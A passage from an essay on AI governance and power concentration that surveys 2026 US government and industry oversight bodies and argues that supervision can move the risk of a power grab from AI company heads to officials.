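The federal government has also created new bodies to coordinate its policy, including the Super Intelligence Force, which the Director of National Intelligence heads. The Force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and has told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 4 November its vice chair, Emil Michael, promised that within two weeks it would publish the existing laws that apply to AI companies. He warned that otherwise Congress might write a law that could kill the industry (The Straits Times, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws that apply*).

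The next day the Justice Department announced its own task force. It will organise prosecutions and advise on new laws, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Its founding memorandum is meant to prevent misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations, and individuals or companies that break the law. The memorandum does not specifically mention misuse by American officials, who in some circumstances would be best placed to seize power.

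OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning a private regulator, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on the body that supervises American stockbrokers. According to Infobae, it should start work in late 2026 or early 2027. Meta and Nvidia oppose it because they think it would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors. It could do so if the founders write standards that only a very rich company can afford to meet, but the objection also suits companies that would rather avoid the rules.

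None of these rules requires companies to sell the models they use internally, to train AI to obey the law over its owner, or to share income from AI with the public. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* includes a headline about an Anthropic pledge to give 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. A 5% stake could pay for useful things, but others would still hold 95% of the shares.

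### When prevention backfires

A government that supervises AI companies gains power over them. Hadshar warns that closer supervision could make it harder for company heads to seize power but easier for officials. The second effect could cancel the first. The forecast by nonplus gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up in control, and about 8 of those points come from routes that involve only the head of an AI company. If supervision halved those 8 points but made the remaining 15 a third larger, the total would rise to 24%.

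The American government can already put a lot of pressure on AI companies. Inc. Russia reports that in June the government restricted Anthropic's exports because of possible vulnerabilities in its Fable model, after which the company temporarily closed access to the model. The concern may have been justified, but officials could use the same power against a company that refused to help them spy on their opponents. The Information reports that Michael has threatened export controls against AI laboratories that don't cooperate with the government. A commenter on Cotra's essay thought the executive branch was more likely to partly or fully nationalise AI companies than a company was to overpower the state. The executive branch could then control what the models aim for and who may use them.

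Dividing supervision among several institutions would reduce this danger. A court could review an order to withdraw a model, for instance, and Congress could have its own technical staff to check the executive's claims. Supervision would be slower, which is a serious drawback if attackers are already using a model. Officials could still act quickly if they were allowed to issue short emergency orders that lapse unless a court confirms them.

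Warnings about concentration of power can also encourage people to compete for it. In a 2023 text message published in *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026), Altman told Elon Musk that OpenAI had helped ensure that neither Google nor anyone else was on a path to "unilateral control" of advanced AI. If he was right, fear of a monopoly produced a strong competitor that made a monopoly less likely. That fear also added another company to the race, and OpenAI is now one of the companies people fear.

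A seller of AI could exploit the same fear between countries. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against* relays a New Yorker report that OpenAI executives once discussed making world powers, including China and Russia, bid against one another for its technology. OpenAI denies anyone took such a plan seriously. Jack Clark, then its policy director, compared the idea to a prisoner's dilemma, because any country that refused to pay would be in danger if the others paid.

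Suppose a country can pay 10, and loses 30 if its rival pays and it doesn't. It does better to pay if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will. Both may then pay 10 just to stay level. According to The New Yorker, OpenAI abandoned the plan only after employees discussed resigning. If so, this is a small example of the kind of human refusal that could disappear if AIs did the work instead.

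Hadshar also worries that detailed accounts of how to seize power could give people ideas, and that those who expect to gain from a power grab would organise against any safeguards. She recommends less hostile language and a focus on measures that are hard to abuse, such as audits and transparency. Saying nothing would do little to protect the public, because the people best placed to seize power probably understand their opportunities already. Voters, judges and junior officers, who could still refuse to help, are more likely to need the warning.
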